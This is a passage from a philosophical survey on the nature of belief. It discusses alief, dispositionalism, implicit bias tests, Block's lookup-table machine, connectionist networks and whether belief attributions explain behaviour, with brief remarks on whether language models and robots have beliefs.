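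She keeps alief but gives it a smaller role than Gendler does. The function of beliefs is to track how things are and, together with desires, to guide action. Aliefs prepare the body to react quickly, and by themselves they affect only the manner in which someone acts. Albahari's test for telling them apart has three steps:

1. Describe the conflict as one between P and not-P.
2. Ask which of the two the person believes, going by her judgements.
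3. Suppose that she believed the other one. Leaving her reflective behaviour aside, how would she act and feel, given what she wants? If she already acts and feels that way, she probably has that belief as well. If she only shows traces of it, she probably has an alief.

Albahari thinks Sally has an alief, because if Sally really thought she was in danger she wouldn't be out on the glass enjoying herself. Fiona acts and feels just as she would if the Skywalk were dangerous, so Albahari concludes that Fiona believes both that it's safe and that it isn't. Albahari also attributes contradictory beliefs to Juliet. But if someone treated people equally and showed a slight bias only in a psychological test, Albahari would call the bias an alief.

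What we conclude about Fiona depends on which behaviour we consider. If she thought that the glass might break, we would expect her to shout to the people standing on it and to stop her children from joining them. If she waves to them from the rim instead, she is acting as if she couldn't bear to be on the platform, not as if it were dangerous. Albahari could say that her waving is reflective behaviour, which the test leaves aside. But the more behaviour we leave aside, the easier it is to find a second belief. Some people with phobias probably would panic about their children. That supports Albahari's claim that cases differ, but it also suggests that not everyone who refuses to step onto the glass has contradictory beliefs.

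### Does a deeper theory do better?

Moore and Botterill deny that in-between cases favour dispositionalism over representationalism. On their view, representationalists can accept that it's sometimes vague what a person believes, and can also explain why. They divide Schwitzgebel's examples into different kinds:

- Someone can't remember that an old friend's name is Konstantin, but picks it out of a list. The information is still in his memory, but he has trouble retrieving it.
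- Antonio feels sure in church that there is a higher power, but doesn't defend religion in debates. He has two conflicting beliefs.
- Ben and Juliet each have a conscious belief that conflicts with some state operating below consciousness. (Their Juliet says that all races are equally beautiful but responds more favourably to images of conventional white beauty.)

A dispositionalist would describe all these people as partly matching a stereotype. Moore and Botterill think that this hides important differences.

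Their distinctions are most useful when evidence other than the original behaviour supports them. The list of names is evidence that the friend's name is still in memory. But they explain Ben's driving either by an old belief that the bridge is open or by mere habit, and nothing in the story shows which is right. They also say little about a Juliet who misjudges essays, since misjudging an essay takes more than a physiological response.

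Schwitzgebel had already granted that representationalism allows in-between cases. He blamed the popular metaphor of a "belief box" for making it sound as if a belief must be either in the box or not. His main complaint is that representationalists commit themselves too early to a picture of how the mind works. In *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), he says he'll abandon dispositionalism if scientists ever find the structure that a person has when she believes that her daughter is at school. *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* adds that it is hard to say which representation causes a given action. When Joe goes to get a beer, he could be using "there is beer in the fridge", "there is beer in the fridge door" or "there is beer in the usual place". A representationalist could answer that we don't know yet which one he is using, but Schwitzgebel doubts that there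 has to be an answer.

Moore and Botterill also object that most beliefs have no stereotype. What a believer does depends on her other mental states too, as Gene's fondness for singing in the rain showed. Some beliefs, such as the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena, hardly affect what most people do. On their view, the belief about beer seems to have a stereotype only because so many people like beer.

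Schwitzgebel could reply that even the belief about Napoleon comes with typical feelings and inferences. Someone who holds it would be surprised to see a plaque marking his death on Elba, and would conclude that he didn't die in Paris. But these reactions depend on her other beliefs, about plaques and where St Helena is, so a full statement of the stereotype would have to mention those too. Lewis's method would allow this, but including them would make Schwitzgebel's theory look much more like ordinary functionalism.

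### Should science give up on belief?

Jenson draws a more radical conclusion from cases like Juliet's. He thinks cognitive scientists should stop using the category of belief, though everyone else can keep using it.

Jenson's argument starts from the physicist Jean Perrin's case for the existence of molecules. Perrin listed thirteen ways of estimating the number of molecules in a mole, a standard quantity of a substance. They relied on very different phenomena, from the motion of tiny particles to radioactive decay, but gave practically the same number. This would be an incredible coincidence if molecules didn't exist. Jenson calls something "fragile" if supposedly reliable methods of detecting it give wildly different results and nobody can adequately explain why. One of his examples is phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought left things when they burned, because wood ash weighs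 less than the original wood but burnt metal weighs more than the original metal.

We can detect beliefs by asking people or by watching what they do. Jenson argues that the results of these two methods conflict so badly that belief is fragile too. Much of his evidence comes from the implicit association test (IAT). In the version he describes, participants first say anonymously how strongly they prefer European Americans or African Americans, if at all. They then sort faces and words as fast as they can with two keys. In one round, they press one key for European American faces and good words such as "joy", and the other for African American faces and bad words such as "hurt". In another round, the pairings are reversed, and most people are slower. Researchers treat the difference in speed as a measure of bias.

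Jenson cites a 2007 review by Lane and colleagues, who compared the two measures using data collected online. Averaged over two race tasks, the preference for white people was 0.80 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*) on the implicit measure and 0.31 in participants' self-reports.

The gap between these figures is large, but both show a preference for white people, so they don't conflict in the way that the weights of wood ash and burnt metal do. They are also averages, so they don't show how far each participant's answer differed from his own test result. Perrin's methods all estimated the same number, but a standard deviation in reaction times isn't the same as a standard deviation in questionnaire answers.

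Both measures also test whom people like, rather than whether they believe what Juliet asserts, that all races are equally intelligent. Jenson replies that preferences are evidence of beliefs. They often are, but a woman can prefer her home town to every other town without believing that it's better.

His other examples have similar problems. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked people which they liked best. People tended to choose the pair on the far right, and explained their choice by its colour or texture. Jenson thinks their words show that they believed the stockings were different, and their choices show that they didn't. But someone who thinks a pair is the nicest would be expected to choose it. They seem to have been wrong about the stockings and about why they chose them, but not to have said one thing and done another. In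 another study, participants refused to wear a sweater that had supposedly belonged to Hitler, even after hearing that it had been thoroughly washed. Jenson says only that some of them would *probably* deny that evil can spread through clothing.

Even if the measures did conflict, we wouldn't have to conclude that there are no beliefs. When two thermometers give different readings, we suspect a faulty thermometer before we doubt that temperature exists. For the IAT to count against belief, it should give a person similar results on different days and help predict what she does outside the laboratory. Jenson cites evidence that the biases it detects influence judgement and behaviour, while *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility* denies that implicit attitudes affect behaviour systematically enough to be beliefs. Psychologists still disagree about how reliable and predictive the test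 is, so Jenson still lacks the trustworthy second measure his argument needs.

It's also possible that both measures work well but detect different things. Jenson favours something like this, and suggests replacing belief with two kinds of state, "automatic" and "control" representations. He compares belief to the category of trees, which everyone can recognise but botanists don't treat as a single group, because some trees are more closely related to certain small plants than to other trees.

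This is a better argument than the one from conflicting measurements, but it needs evidence that belief is no more useful to psychologists than "tree" is to botanists. Jenson takes his idea of robustness from the philosopher William Wimsatt, who recommends finding out where different methods agree and explaining why they sometimes don't. In everyday cases they agree extremely well. For example, Nora looks out of the window, says that it's raining and takes her umbrella. Juliet's case shows that the methods can disagree about someone's beliefs about race, but not that psychologists should stop attributing beliefs about the weather.

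When someone's words and actions do disagree, we might learn more from Jenson's two kinds of state than from the verdict that the person is in between believing and not believing. He imagines Sarah, a civil rights activist and university admissions officer who rejects a disproportionate number of applicants with typically African American names. If an automatic representation takes over when she is tired, she should be fairer in the morning than at the end of a long day. The university could check this by shuffling the applications and comparing her decisions at different hours.

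## Does it matter what goes on inside the system?

Jenson hoped to explain Sarah's decisions by finding the inner state that produced them. But suppose two systems always behave the same way and differ only inside. Could one have beliefs and the other none?

Rudolfo, the tax lawyer who stepped out of a spacecraft, seems to believe that a field goal is worth three points, whatever is in his head. Schwitzgebel also imagines an alien whose insides are as unlike ours as possible. It sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees, recoils in horror, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. Most people would say it believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. He then imagines the reverse, a being whose insides are as much like ours as possible, but which has no tendency to avoid plaid dungarees, dislike them or agree with a friend who dislikes them. It seems right to say that this being doesn't believe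 they are hideous.

These cases suggest that the inside doesn't matter. Ned Block's machine suggests that it does.

### A machine that looks up its replies

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, starts from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by responding to words like "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore sets a harder condition, which is that the machine must be able to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. He then describes a machine that meets it for an hour:

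1. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. To keep the replies in character, they might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
2. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

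The list is finite, because there is a limit to how much anyone can type in an hour. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because it never works anything out. If it produces a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, and it's just as hard to say the machine has beliefs. Suppose it types that its sister lives in Leeds and, twenty minutes later, that she is coming down from Yorkshire by train. If Aunt Bertha made these remarks, one belief about her sister would help to explain both. Nothing in the machine does the same, because the programmers just put both remarks in the same conversation. Many functionalists can agree that the machine has no beliefs, since they define beliefs as inner states that work together to produce behaviour. The machine is mainly a problem for people who think the right behaviour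 is enough for belief.

One could object that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent", because people normally judge intelligence by what someone can do. Block replies with the example of Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius because he copies each one's moves against the other. We can see that his games aren't evidence of how intelligent he is without redefining the word.

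Block also doesn't think that a thinker must resemble us inside. If we met Martians, traded with them and enjoyed their films, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because psychologists found that their minds worked differently. He claims only that at least one way of producing intelligent behaviour doesn't count as intelligence. So our intuitions about the alien and the machine conflict only if the alien might turn out to be such a machine. When we hear about Rudolfo, we probably assume that he is working things out in his head. If a surgeon found a tape there of every conversation he could ever have, many of us would change our minds about him.

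*Behaviorism and psychologism: Why Block's argument against behaviorism is unsound* holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. One might try to show this by asking the machine about this morning's news. Block answers that an intelligent person might not know the news either, having been on a desert island for 25 years, and that the programmers could keep updating the machine's list of responses. He also extends the example to a robot whose senses can register only a finite number of different inputs, as a camera with a fixed number of black and white dots does. Programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence of those inputs. If such a robot is conceivable, no test of its behaviour would reveal that it lacks intelligence.

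### A machine too big to build

Block mentions a more economical version in which the programmers write just one reply to each possible remark at each point in the conversation. But even this machine would be absurdly large. If the interrogator can choose between *k* remarks at every turn, there are *k* ways to begin, *k*² ways to take the first two turns, and so on. For a conversation of *n* turns, the number of replies the programmers have to write is:

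k + k² + … + kⁿ

With two possible remarks and ten turns, this comes to 2,046 replies. With a thousand possible remarks, each further turn multiplies the total by about a thousand, so it reaches about 10³⁰ for ten turns and 10⁸¹ for 27, which is more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰). Real interrogators can choose from far more than a thousand remarks, and an hour leaves time for more than 27 turns.

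So nobody could build the machine. This doesn't help someone who says that thinking *just is* having the right behavioural capacities, because a definition should also give the right answer about things that will never exist. Superficialists can hardly complain that the example is far-fetched, since no block of balsa wood could behave like someone who hates dungarees either. But we have some reason to be cautious, because we have never come across anything like a machine with more entries than there are atoms, and our intuitions about it may not be very reliable.

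The size matters more when we are judging real systems. If we built a machine that replied sensibly for an hour, whatever we typed, it would have to produce most of its replies without looking up whole conversations. Its behaviour would therefore be good evidence of how it works inside, even if Block is right that there is more to thinking than behaviour. But it is easy to build a machine with prepared answers to fifty familiar questions, so to rule that out we have to ask questions nobody could have prepared for.

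### Mary, Ruth and Sally

In a less extreme example, as Stich describes it, Dennett imagines two robots, Ruth and Sally, each built to act like a woman called Mary. Ruth's inner processes match Mary's as closely as you like, though she may be made of different materials. Sally does the same things as Ruth but uses a quite different computational strategy, so her delays and errors may not match Mary's. Dennett thinks there is no difference between the three from the intentional stance, because we can predict their actions equally well by attributing Mary's beliefs and desires to them.

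Whether Sally's errors matter depends on what they are. Suppose all three buy bread for £2.60 and milk for £1.70. Mary and Ruth forget to carry the pound when they add up the pence, and make the total £3.30. Sally makes it £4.30. On almost any theory, Sally has a different belief from the other two about what she owes, and she will hand over a different amount. They can still agree about the price of the milk. If Mary often forgets to carry and Sally never does, they also have different dispositions to draw conclusions, which Schwitzgebel counts as part of the surface. So where their errors differ, Mary and Sally differ on the surface.

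If Mary takes four seconds to reach the right total and Sally takes a thousandth of a second, it would be odd to conclude that only one of them believes that she owes £4.30. Dennett also doubts that any two people have the same program, given how much they differ in nature and upbringing. If believing the same thing as Mary required reaching it by the same process, even her sister might never share her beliefs.

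### Letting psychology define belief

Delays can still show how someone thinks, and psychofunctionalists consider this relevant to what belief is. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who are psychofunctionalists as well as representationalists, think psychologists have to discover what makes a structured mental representation a belief, by studying how people acquire, store and change their beliefs. If the findings conflict with common sense, they think we should reject the common-sense view.

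Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment by Jerome Bruner and colleagues in which people sorted a pack of cards. People told to make a pile of the spades and clubs were much faster, and made fewer mistakes, than people told to make a pile of the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, even though both instructions pick out the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think the second group was slower because their representation of the task contained "not", so after recognising a spade they still had to work out that it was neither a diamond nor a heart. A dispositionalist can say that these people are disposed to sort more slowly, but this doesn't explain why they do.

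Their favourite evidence concerns cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had participants spend a long time turning knobs, then asked them to tell the next participants that it had been fun. They paid some participants $20 for this lie and others $1. Those paid $1 later said they had enjoyed the task more than those paid $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 seemed a good enough reason to lie, but people who had lied for $1 found this hard to reconcile with thinking of themselves as good people, and relieved the discomfort by coming to believe that the task had been fun.

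Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat this as an instance of a law about belief. Evidence against what we believe makes us uncomfortable, and we get rid of the discomfort in whatever way is easiest, which often isn't the most rational. If they are right, responding badly to a conflict among our beliefs is part of how beliefs work, rather than a failure to do what believers do.

But these are laws about human beings. An alien who calmly changed its mind whenever the evidence changed would break the law about dissonance, yet it would seem a better believer than we are. And if Sally sorted the cards equally fast under both instructions, we would still think she believed she had to pick out the spades and clubs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could reply that a believer has to obey only some of the laws of human psychology, but then they would have to say which ones, and it's hard to see how experiments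 on humans could settle that.

In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, Schwitzgebel agrees that a deep explanation is a virtue when we have one, but he doesn't think we have one for belief. Scientists have good evidence that the visual system represents motion in particular parts of the visual field, but he sees no comparable evidence that everyone who believes there is beer in the fridge has a representation with just that content. The card experiment suggests that people represent instructions in a structured way. He can accept that such representations explain how humans sort cards without making them part of the definition of belief.

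### Why stay on the surface?

Schwitzgebel's positive argument for superficialism is that the surface is what we care about. Suppose your friend Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and your friend Jordan acts, feels and reasons just as she does but has a very different inner architecture. We could say that only Trina "believes" this and that Jordan "schmelieves" it. But we would then need a third word for what they have in common, and we would use that word whenever we were choosing a birthday present or talking about people whose insides we had never examined. Schwitzgebel thinks that what Trina and Jordan have in common is what we should have meant by "belief" all along.

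This is a good argument for having a superficial word, but it doesn't show that a deeper one would be useless. A psychologist who wanted to change Trina's and Jordan's minds might need to know that each would respond to a different method.

The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko agrees that it is useful to attribute beliefs, but he thinks our ordinary concept of belief is deep, in that people take beliefs to be stored inner states that cause behaviour. If there are no such states, he thinks, the concept misleads us and needs revising, although we can still truly say that someone believes something. Schwitzgebel replies that the ordinary concept has both deep and superficial strands. People say that someone acted *because* of what she believed, but they also say that a glass broke because it was fragile, without thinking that fragility is a separate object stored in the glass.

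Schwitzgebel adds that Posłajko should be happy to extend the concept of belief to robots and language models, since on Posłajko's view no deeper fact about belief prevents this. He introduces the term "belief*", which requires the right behaviour and the right transitions between states, but no conscious experience. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently outputs this when asked, relies on it in answering related questions, rarely outputs anything that contradicts it, and continues to do all this unless it receives contrary evidence.

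The models he tried in March 2025 did well on questions about Paris but not on everything. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it was only sometimes correct. One of its answers began with iron and ended with cobalt, the correct element. He didn't think it had a belief* about the answer.

Schwitzgebel expects robots to make such talk unavoidable. Suppose a nursing robot puts a patient's pills in a drawer and someone secretly moves them. When the pills are due, the robot goes to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anyone has moved them. It's natural to say the robot thought the pills were there. He predicts that people will soon drop the asterisk, even if they still disagree about whether robots are conscious.

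Block's machine would presumably have beliefs* too, because a careful team of programmers could make all of Aunt Bertha's replies stable and coherent. Attributing beliefs* to it is harmless if we only want to predict what it will type. Schwitzgebel can still deny that it fully believes anything, on the grounds that it has no experiences. But Block thinks it has no intelligence because of how it produces its replies, and this objection doesn't depend on any link between consciousness and belief.

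### Sixteen propositions in one network

Superficialists think that whether we have beliefs depends little on what scientists might find inside us. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), however, argue in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that some discoveries would show that there are no beliefs at all.

They think people ordinarily take beliefs to be separate states that can act one at a time. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. Suppose a butler says that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He might have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. We assume there is usually a fact about which he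 relied on, even if we can't find out.

Older models of memory fit this assumption. In a semantic network, for example, each proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete one node without touching the others, and can check whether a search passed through it.

Ramsey and his co-authors built a different kind of model, which they called Network A. It consisted of simple units with adjustable connections between them, and it judged whether sixteen propositions were true or false. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have legs". The researchers coded each proposition as sixteen ones and zeros, with eight digits for the animal and eight for the feature:

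| Proposition | Animal | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 |
| Dogs have paws | 11000011 | 00110011 |

These digits set the values of sixteen input units, x₁ to x₁₆. The input units fed four hidden units, which fed a single output unit. In networks of this type, each hidden unit multiplies every input by the strength, or weight, of its connection, adds the results together with a fixed number called a bias, and converts the total into a value between 0 and 1:

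hⱼ = f(w₁ⱼx₁ + … + w₁₆ⱼx₁₆ + bⱼ)

The output unit does the same with the four hidden values. A training procedure adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also got some new propositions right, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

If every unit was connected to every unit in the next layer, Network A had 68 weights and five biases, or 73 adjustable numbers. None of them is used only for "Dogs have fur". That proposition switches on eight input units, and "Dogs have paws" switches on six of the same eight. Both also go through the same four hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one proposition, and not another, helped to produce a given answer.

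They then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, this would have meant adding a node. But Network B's weights and biases differed from Network A's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the new proposition. Both networks had the information that dogs have fur, but they shared no feature of their weights or units that a scientist could use to pick out all the systems with that information.

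They conclude only that if human memory works like this, and if the network describes our psychology and not just the wiring beneath it, then there are no beliefs, just as there is no phlogiston. They don't argue that human memory does work like this. Someone who is sure that people have beliefs can use the same reasoning to conclude that human memory isn't like Network A. There is some independent reason to think so, since Henry can learn where his keys are from a single sentence, without massive retraining.

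### Looking for the separate states elsewhere

Perhaps the separate states are there, but we have to describe the network differently to see them. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knew the system could erase that sentence and leave the rest alone. Ramsey and colleagues admit that such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, but they think it's up to their critics to find one. Researchers can now look for such codes in language models by measuring the models' internal states.

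The patterns of activity in the hidden units are an obvious place to look for beliefs, but they differ from a person's beliefs in duration and number. In Network A, "Dogs have fur" produces one set of four values in these units, and each of the other propositions produces its own. Each pattern lasts only while the network is processing the proposition, whereas a standing belief, such as the belief that kangaroos are marsupials, can last for years. A person also has many beliefs at once, but the network cannot have many patterns at once.

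One could therefore identify the standing belief with the network's *disposition* to produce the pattern, since the disposition lasts as long as the weights do. Ramsey and colleagues reply that the same weights underlie all these dispositions, so we still can't say that one was active while another wasn't.

This is convincing for Network A, which takes in one proposition and gives one answer, but less so for a network that reasons in steps. Suppose such a network represented Clouseau's thinking, and it went through the pattern for "The train is out of service" on the way to "The butler is lying", but never through the pattern for "The hotel is closed". We could then say that it had used its information about the train but not about the hotel, even though it stored both in the same weights.

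A higher-level description might also reveal what Networks A and B have in common. Two jars of gas can be at the same temperature even though their molecules are in different positions, because temperature depends on the molecules' average energy. Two networks might likewise have different weights but group the propositions in similar ways. That similarity would answer the complaint that they share nothing a scientist could use. But we would still need something like the steps in Clouseau's reasoning to show that their beliefs can act singly.

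### Did anyone think beliefs were separate?

Other critics deny that everyday psychology includes any claims about how the mind stores information. Bogdan (2015) argues that it is a social practice of gathering, using and sharing information about one another, not an early scientific theory of the mind's design. If so, discoveries about that design can't refute it. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* makes the related point that connectionism can fail to vindicate everyday psychology without showing that it is false. Similarly, quantum physics doesn't vindicate our ordinary views about furniture, but it doesn't show that there are no tables and chairs.

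These critics need to account for our feeling that Clouseau used one belief and not the other. They could say this means only that he would have reached a different conclusion without the belief he used. An example from Ramsey and colleagues makes this difficult. Alice wants to send some emails and to talk to her research assistant, and she can do both at her office. Today she goes there only to see her assistant. But if she hadn't wanted to see him, she might still have gone to send the emails. So we can't identify the reason she acted on by asking whether she would have stayed at home without it.

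To find out why Alice went, a superficialist could look at more of her behaviour, such as what she was thinking about on the way and whether she went home without switching on her computer. This will often be enough. Where it isn't, Schwitzgebel can say that there may be no answer, as he does about which representation sends Joe to the fridge. Ramsey and colleagues claim only that people assume there is *generally* an answer, so a few exceptions wouldn't undermine their claim. But people can assume that Alice had one reason and not another without assuming that her brain keeps each reason in a separate place.

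Even if common sense does require separate states, it could be wrong about that and still be right that there are beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues accept that the planets exist even though Ptolemy was badly wrong about them. They have no general rule for telling whether a mistaken theory is about something real, as his was, or about nothing, as the theory of phlogiston was, and they call the decision a judgement call. Lewis's looser definition suggests making it by asking how many of the platitudes about belief would survive. We can't learn much from Network A, because it only judges sentences. But if human memory turned out to work in a similar way, Nora would still see the rain, conclude that she needed an umbrella and take one.

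## Do belief attributions explain behaviour, or does only the mechanism?

Saying that Nora took an umbrella because she believed it was raining seems to explain her behaviour. But functionalists define that belief partly by its tendency to make people take umbrellas. In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, a candidate for a medical degree says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". This explains nothing, because a dormitive virtue is just a power to put people to sleep. If a belief is just whatever causes certain behaviour, citing it may not explain that behaviour either, and the real explanation may lie in Nora's brain.

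### Three children and one wrong answer

Suppose three children work out 93 − 58 and all write 45, when the right answer is 35.

- Priya uses the right method but misremembers 8 − 5 as 4. She borrows ten for the units, so that 13 − 8 = 5, which leaves 8 in the tens column. Then she takes 5 from 8 and writes 4.
- Leo doesn't borrow properly. He adds ten to the 3, so that 13 − 8 = 5, but he forgets to reduce the 9, so he writes 9 − 5 = 4.
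- Hana never borrows. She always takes the smaller digit from the larger, so she writes 8 − 3 = 5 and 9 − 5 = 4.

All three now believe that 93 − 58 = 45, and we can predict a good deal from this. They will say "45" if the teacher asks, and they will mark a classmate's 35 wrong. If they take 93p to a shop and spend 58p, they will expect to have 45p left. But we can't predict how they will do on other sums:

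| Sum | Right answer | Priya | Leo | Hana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 − 58 | 35 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 84 − 57 | 27 | 27 | 37 | 33 |
| 87 − 52 | 35 | 45 | 35 | 35 |

Priya gets 84 − 57 right because she never has to take 5 from 8. Leo and Hana get 87 − 52 right because it needs no borrowing. A teacher who knows only what the children believe about 93 − 58 can't tell which of them needs help with borrowing.

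How much we can predict from a belief depends on which belief we cite. Priya has a second mistaken belief, that 8 − 5 = 4, and anyone who knows about it and knows that her method is sound can fill in her whole column. So her case doesn't quite show that beliefs predict one thing and mechanisms another.

### Is it like the sleeping pill?

The candidate's answer, that opium has the power to cause sleep, is useless because the examiners had asked *why* it does. But if a patient took three pills and dozed off, and we were told that the blue one has the power to cause sleep, we would learn that he wasn't simply tired and that the other two may be harmless. In the same way, "Hana wrote 45 because she thought it was the answer" rules out a slip of the pen and a joke, though it doesn't explain why she thought so.

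Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, defends a similar reply, which he finds in Gilbert Ryle. Ryle, like Schwitzgebel after him, compared having a belief to a glass's being brittle. When a stone hits a glass and shatters it, the glass's brittleness isn't a further event, but it implies that the glass would also have shattered if someone had twisted it sharply. Similarly, citing a belief explains an action by showing how the action fits a wider pattern.

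Curry admits that such explanations can look uninformative. His example is Patrick, a graduate student who fetches a bottle of the meal-replacement drink Soylent because he believes it's delicious. People who know Patrick learn almost nothing from this explanation. But if Paula Deen, a celebrity cook known for deep-frying, went to the fridge for a Soylent, people would be very surprised to learn that she finds it delicious.

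Unlike the pill's power, beliefs also have many typical causes and effects. When we learn from Hana's worksheet that she believes the answer is 45, we also learn what change she'll expect in the shop. Explaining an action by a belief is empty only if we infer the belief from that action alone and predict nothing else from the belief.

Morton, in *Saving belief from (internalist) epistemology*, suspects that the functional definition is either false or empty. It's false if it implies that a person's evidence determines what she will believe, because people notice different things and start from different opinions. If it requires only that beliefs tend to become more coherent, it is too easy to satisfy. Morton compares this to defining a moose as a member of any kind whose members interact to produce more members of that kind. Conjectures and hypotheses also take part in inference, so inference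 alone can't pick out beliefs. This is a good objection to a definition based only on inference, but the usual definition also includes action, and people don't normally spend money on the basis of a mere conjecture.

### Does the realizer do all the work?

A different argument, associated with the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, accepts that belief attributions are informative but denies that beliefs, as role functionalists understand them, cause anything. Suppose that a state of Hana's brain, N, makes her hand write 45.

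1. N is enough to cause the movement of her hand, given the rest of her body and surroundings.
2. Events don't have two separate sufficient causes, except in unusual cases, such as when two assassins shoot the same man at the same moment.
3. Hana's believing that the answer is 45 isn't the same thing as N, because Leo could have the same belief with a different brain state.
4. So Hana's belief didn't cause her hand to move.

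Realizer functionalists reject step 3, because they identify Hana's belief with N. Role functionalists need another reply.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit offered one, which they called program explanation. Suppose a sealed glass flask cracks when the water in it boils. Particular molecules break the glass, but because the water is boiling, *some* molecules or other were almost bound to break it. Jackson and Pettit say the boiling "programs for" the crack, much as a computer program ensures a certain output, although the circuits produce it. Someone who tracked only the molecules that broke the glass wouldn't know that others would have broken it if those had missed. Similarly, if slightly different neurons had fired in Hana's brain, she would still have written 45, and we learn this from her belief rather than from N.

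On this reply, N did produce the movement. Other philosophers doubt that producing something is the only way to cause it. Curry uses Ned Hall's distinction between production, in which a cause brings about its effect, and dependence, in which the effect wouldn't have happened without the cause. On James Woodward's version of dependence, a belief causes an action if changing the belief would change the action. A teacher can test this with Hana or Leo by convincing the child that the answer is 35 and seeing what the child writes next time. The teacher doesn't need to know anything about either child's neurons.

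People seem to think of dependence when they explain what someone did on purpose. Curry cites experiments by Tania Lombrozo in which an outcome depended on two people who both acted intentionally. Participants gave the two very similar ratings as causes, even though one lacked the physical connection to the outcome that production requires. This is evidence about what people mean by "because", but it doesn't refute Kim. He could point out that the teacher can't change Hana's belief without also changing Hana's brain, so the teacher's experiment can't show whether the belief or the brain made the difference.

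That is true, but if it counts against beliefs as causes, it seems to count against many other causes too. Nobody can stop water from boiling without changing how its molecules move, and nobody can change a neuron without changing its atoms. Kim tried to keep the argument from spreading this far by saying that large things have powers their parts lack. A ten-kilogram table, for example, can crush something that none of its atoms could. But this reply protects boiling and neurons only if they are more like the table's weight than like Hana's belief, and it isn't obvious why they would be.

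### Thermostats and real patterns

None of these replies establishes which systems have beliefs. In 1979, the computer scientist John McCarthy was willing to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, too hot or all right. He agreed that we can understand a thermostat perfectly well without attributing beliefs to it, and thought such attributions were most useful for systems whose structure we don't know.

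In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argues that a pattern is real if there is a more efficient way to describe the data than listing them one by one. For example, a picture might have 900 dots that form alternating black and white squares, except that nine dots are the wrong colour. Listing every dot's colour takes 900 bits, one per dot. Stating the rule and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. Ten bits are enough to identify any dot, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the nine exceptions take 90 bits, and the rule needs only a few more. If the colours were random, there would almost certainly be no such shortcut. For Dennett, the pattern is real even if nobody has noticed it and even though it has exceptions.

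"Takes the smaller digit from the larger" is a real pattern in this sense, because it replaces a whole worksheet of Hana's answers with one line. Her belief about 93 − 58 does the same for what she says in class, what she marks wrong and what she expects in the shop. But "the thermostat believes that it's below 65 degrees, so it closes the switch" is no shorter than "the thermostat closes the switch below 65 degrees". The belief is no more general either, because "a thermostat set to 65" also covers both electronic thermostats and those with metal strips.

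According to the "unity condition" in Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), we may attribute beliefs and desires only when doing so unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. Bennett imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus always leads to one kind of movement, so there is no reason to mention what the creature wants or thinks. Another animal might get its food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. The situations in which it acts may have in common only that it can do something there to get food, and its movements may be alike only in tending to get it food.

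Animals make mistakes, such as snapping at a piece of bark that looks like a fly, so Bennett has to adjust his account. He compares each situation with similar ones in which food really is available, and asks whether the animal's movement would probably get it food in those situations.

He uses the same method to decide *what* an animal thinks. Suppose a monkey gives a warning call. It might want the others to climb a tree, or it might want them to think there is a leopard nearby. If all its calls tend to send the others up trees, we have no reason to suppose it wants anything more. But if it also calls when they could use the information in some other way, its calls may have nothing in common except that they get the others to act as they should when a leopard is nearby.

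A thermostat fails Bennett's condition because it does only one thing in response to one thing. A more elaborate heating system might light the boiler, close the blinds or order more fuel, depending on which would warm the room. Its actions would have less in common apart from their effect on the temperature, so it would come closer to meeting the condition. Bennett accepts that systems can meet the condition to different degrees, but he thinks ordinary thermostats don't meet it at all.

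The children easily meet the condition. Writing "45", saying it aloud and complaining about the change in a shop involve different stimuli and different muscles, but they would all make sense if 93 − 58 were 45. Bennett allows that chemistry could explain each episode separately, and more deeply, but he doesn't think it would show why they belong together.

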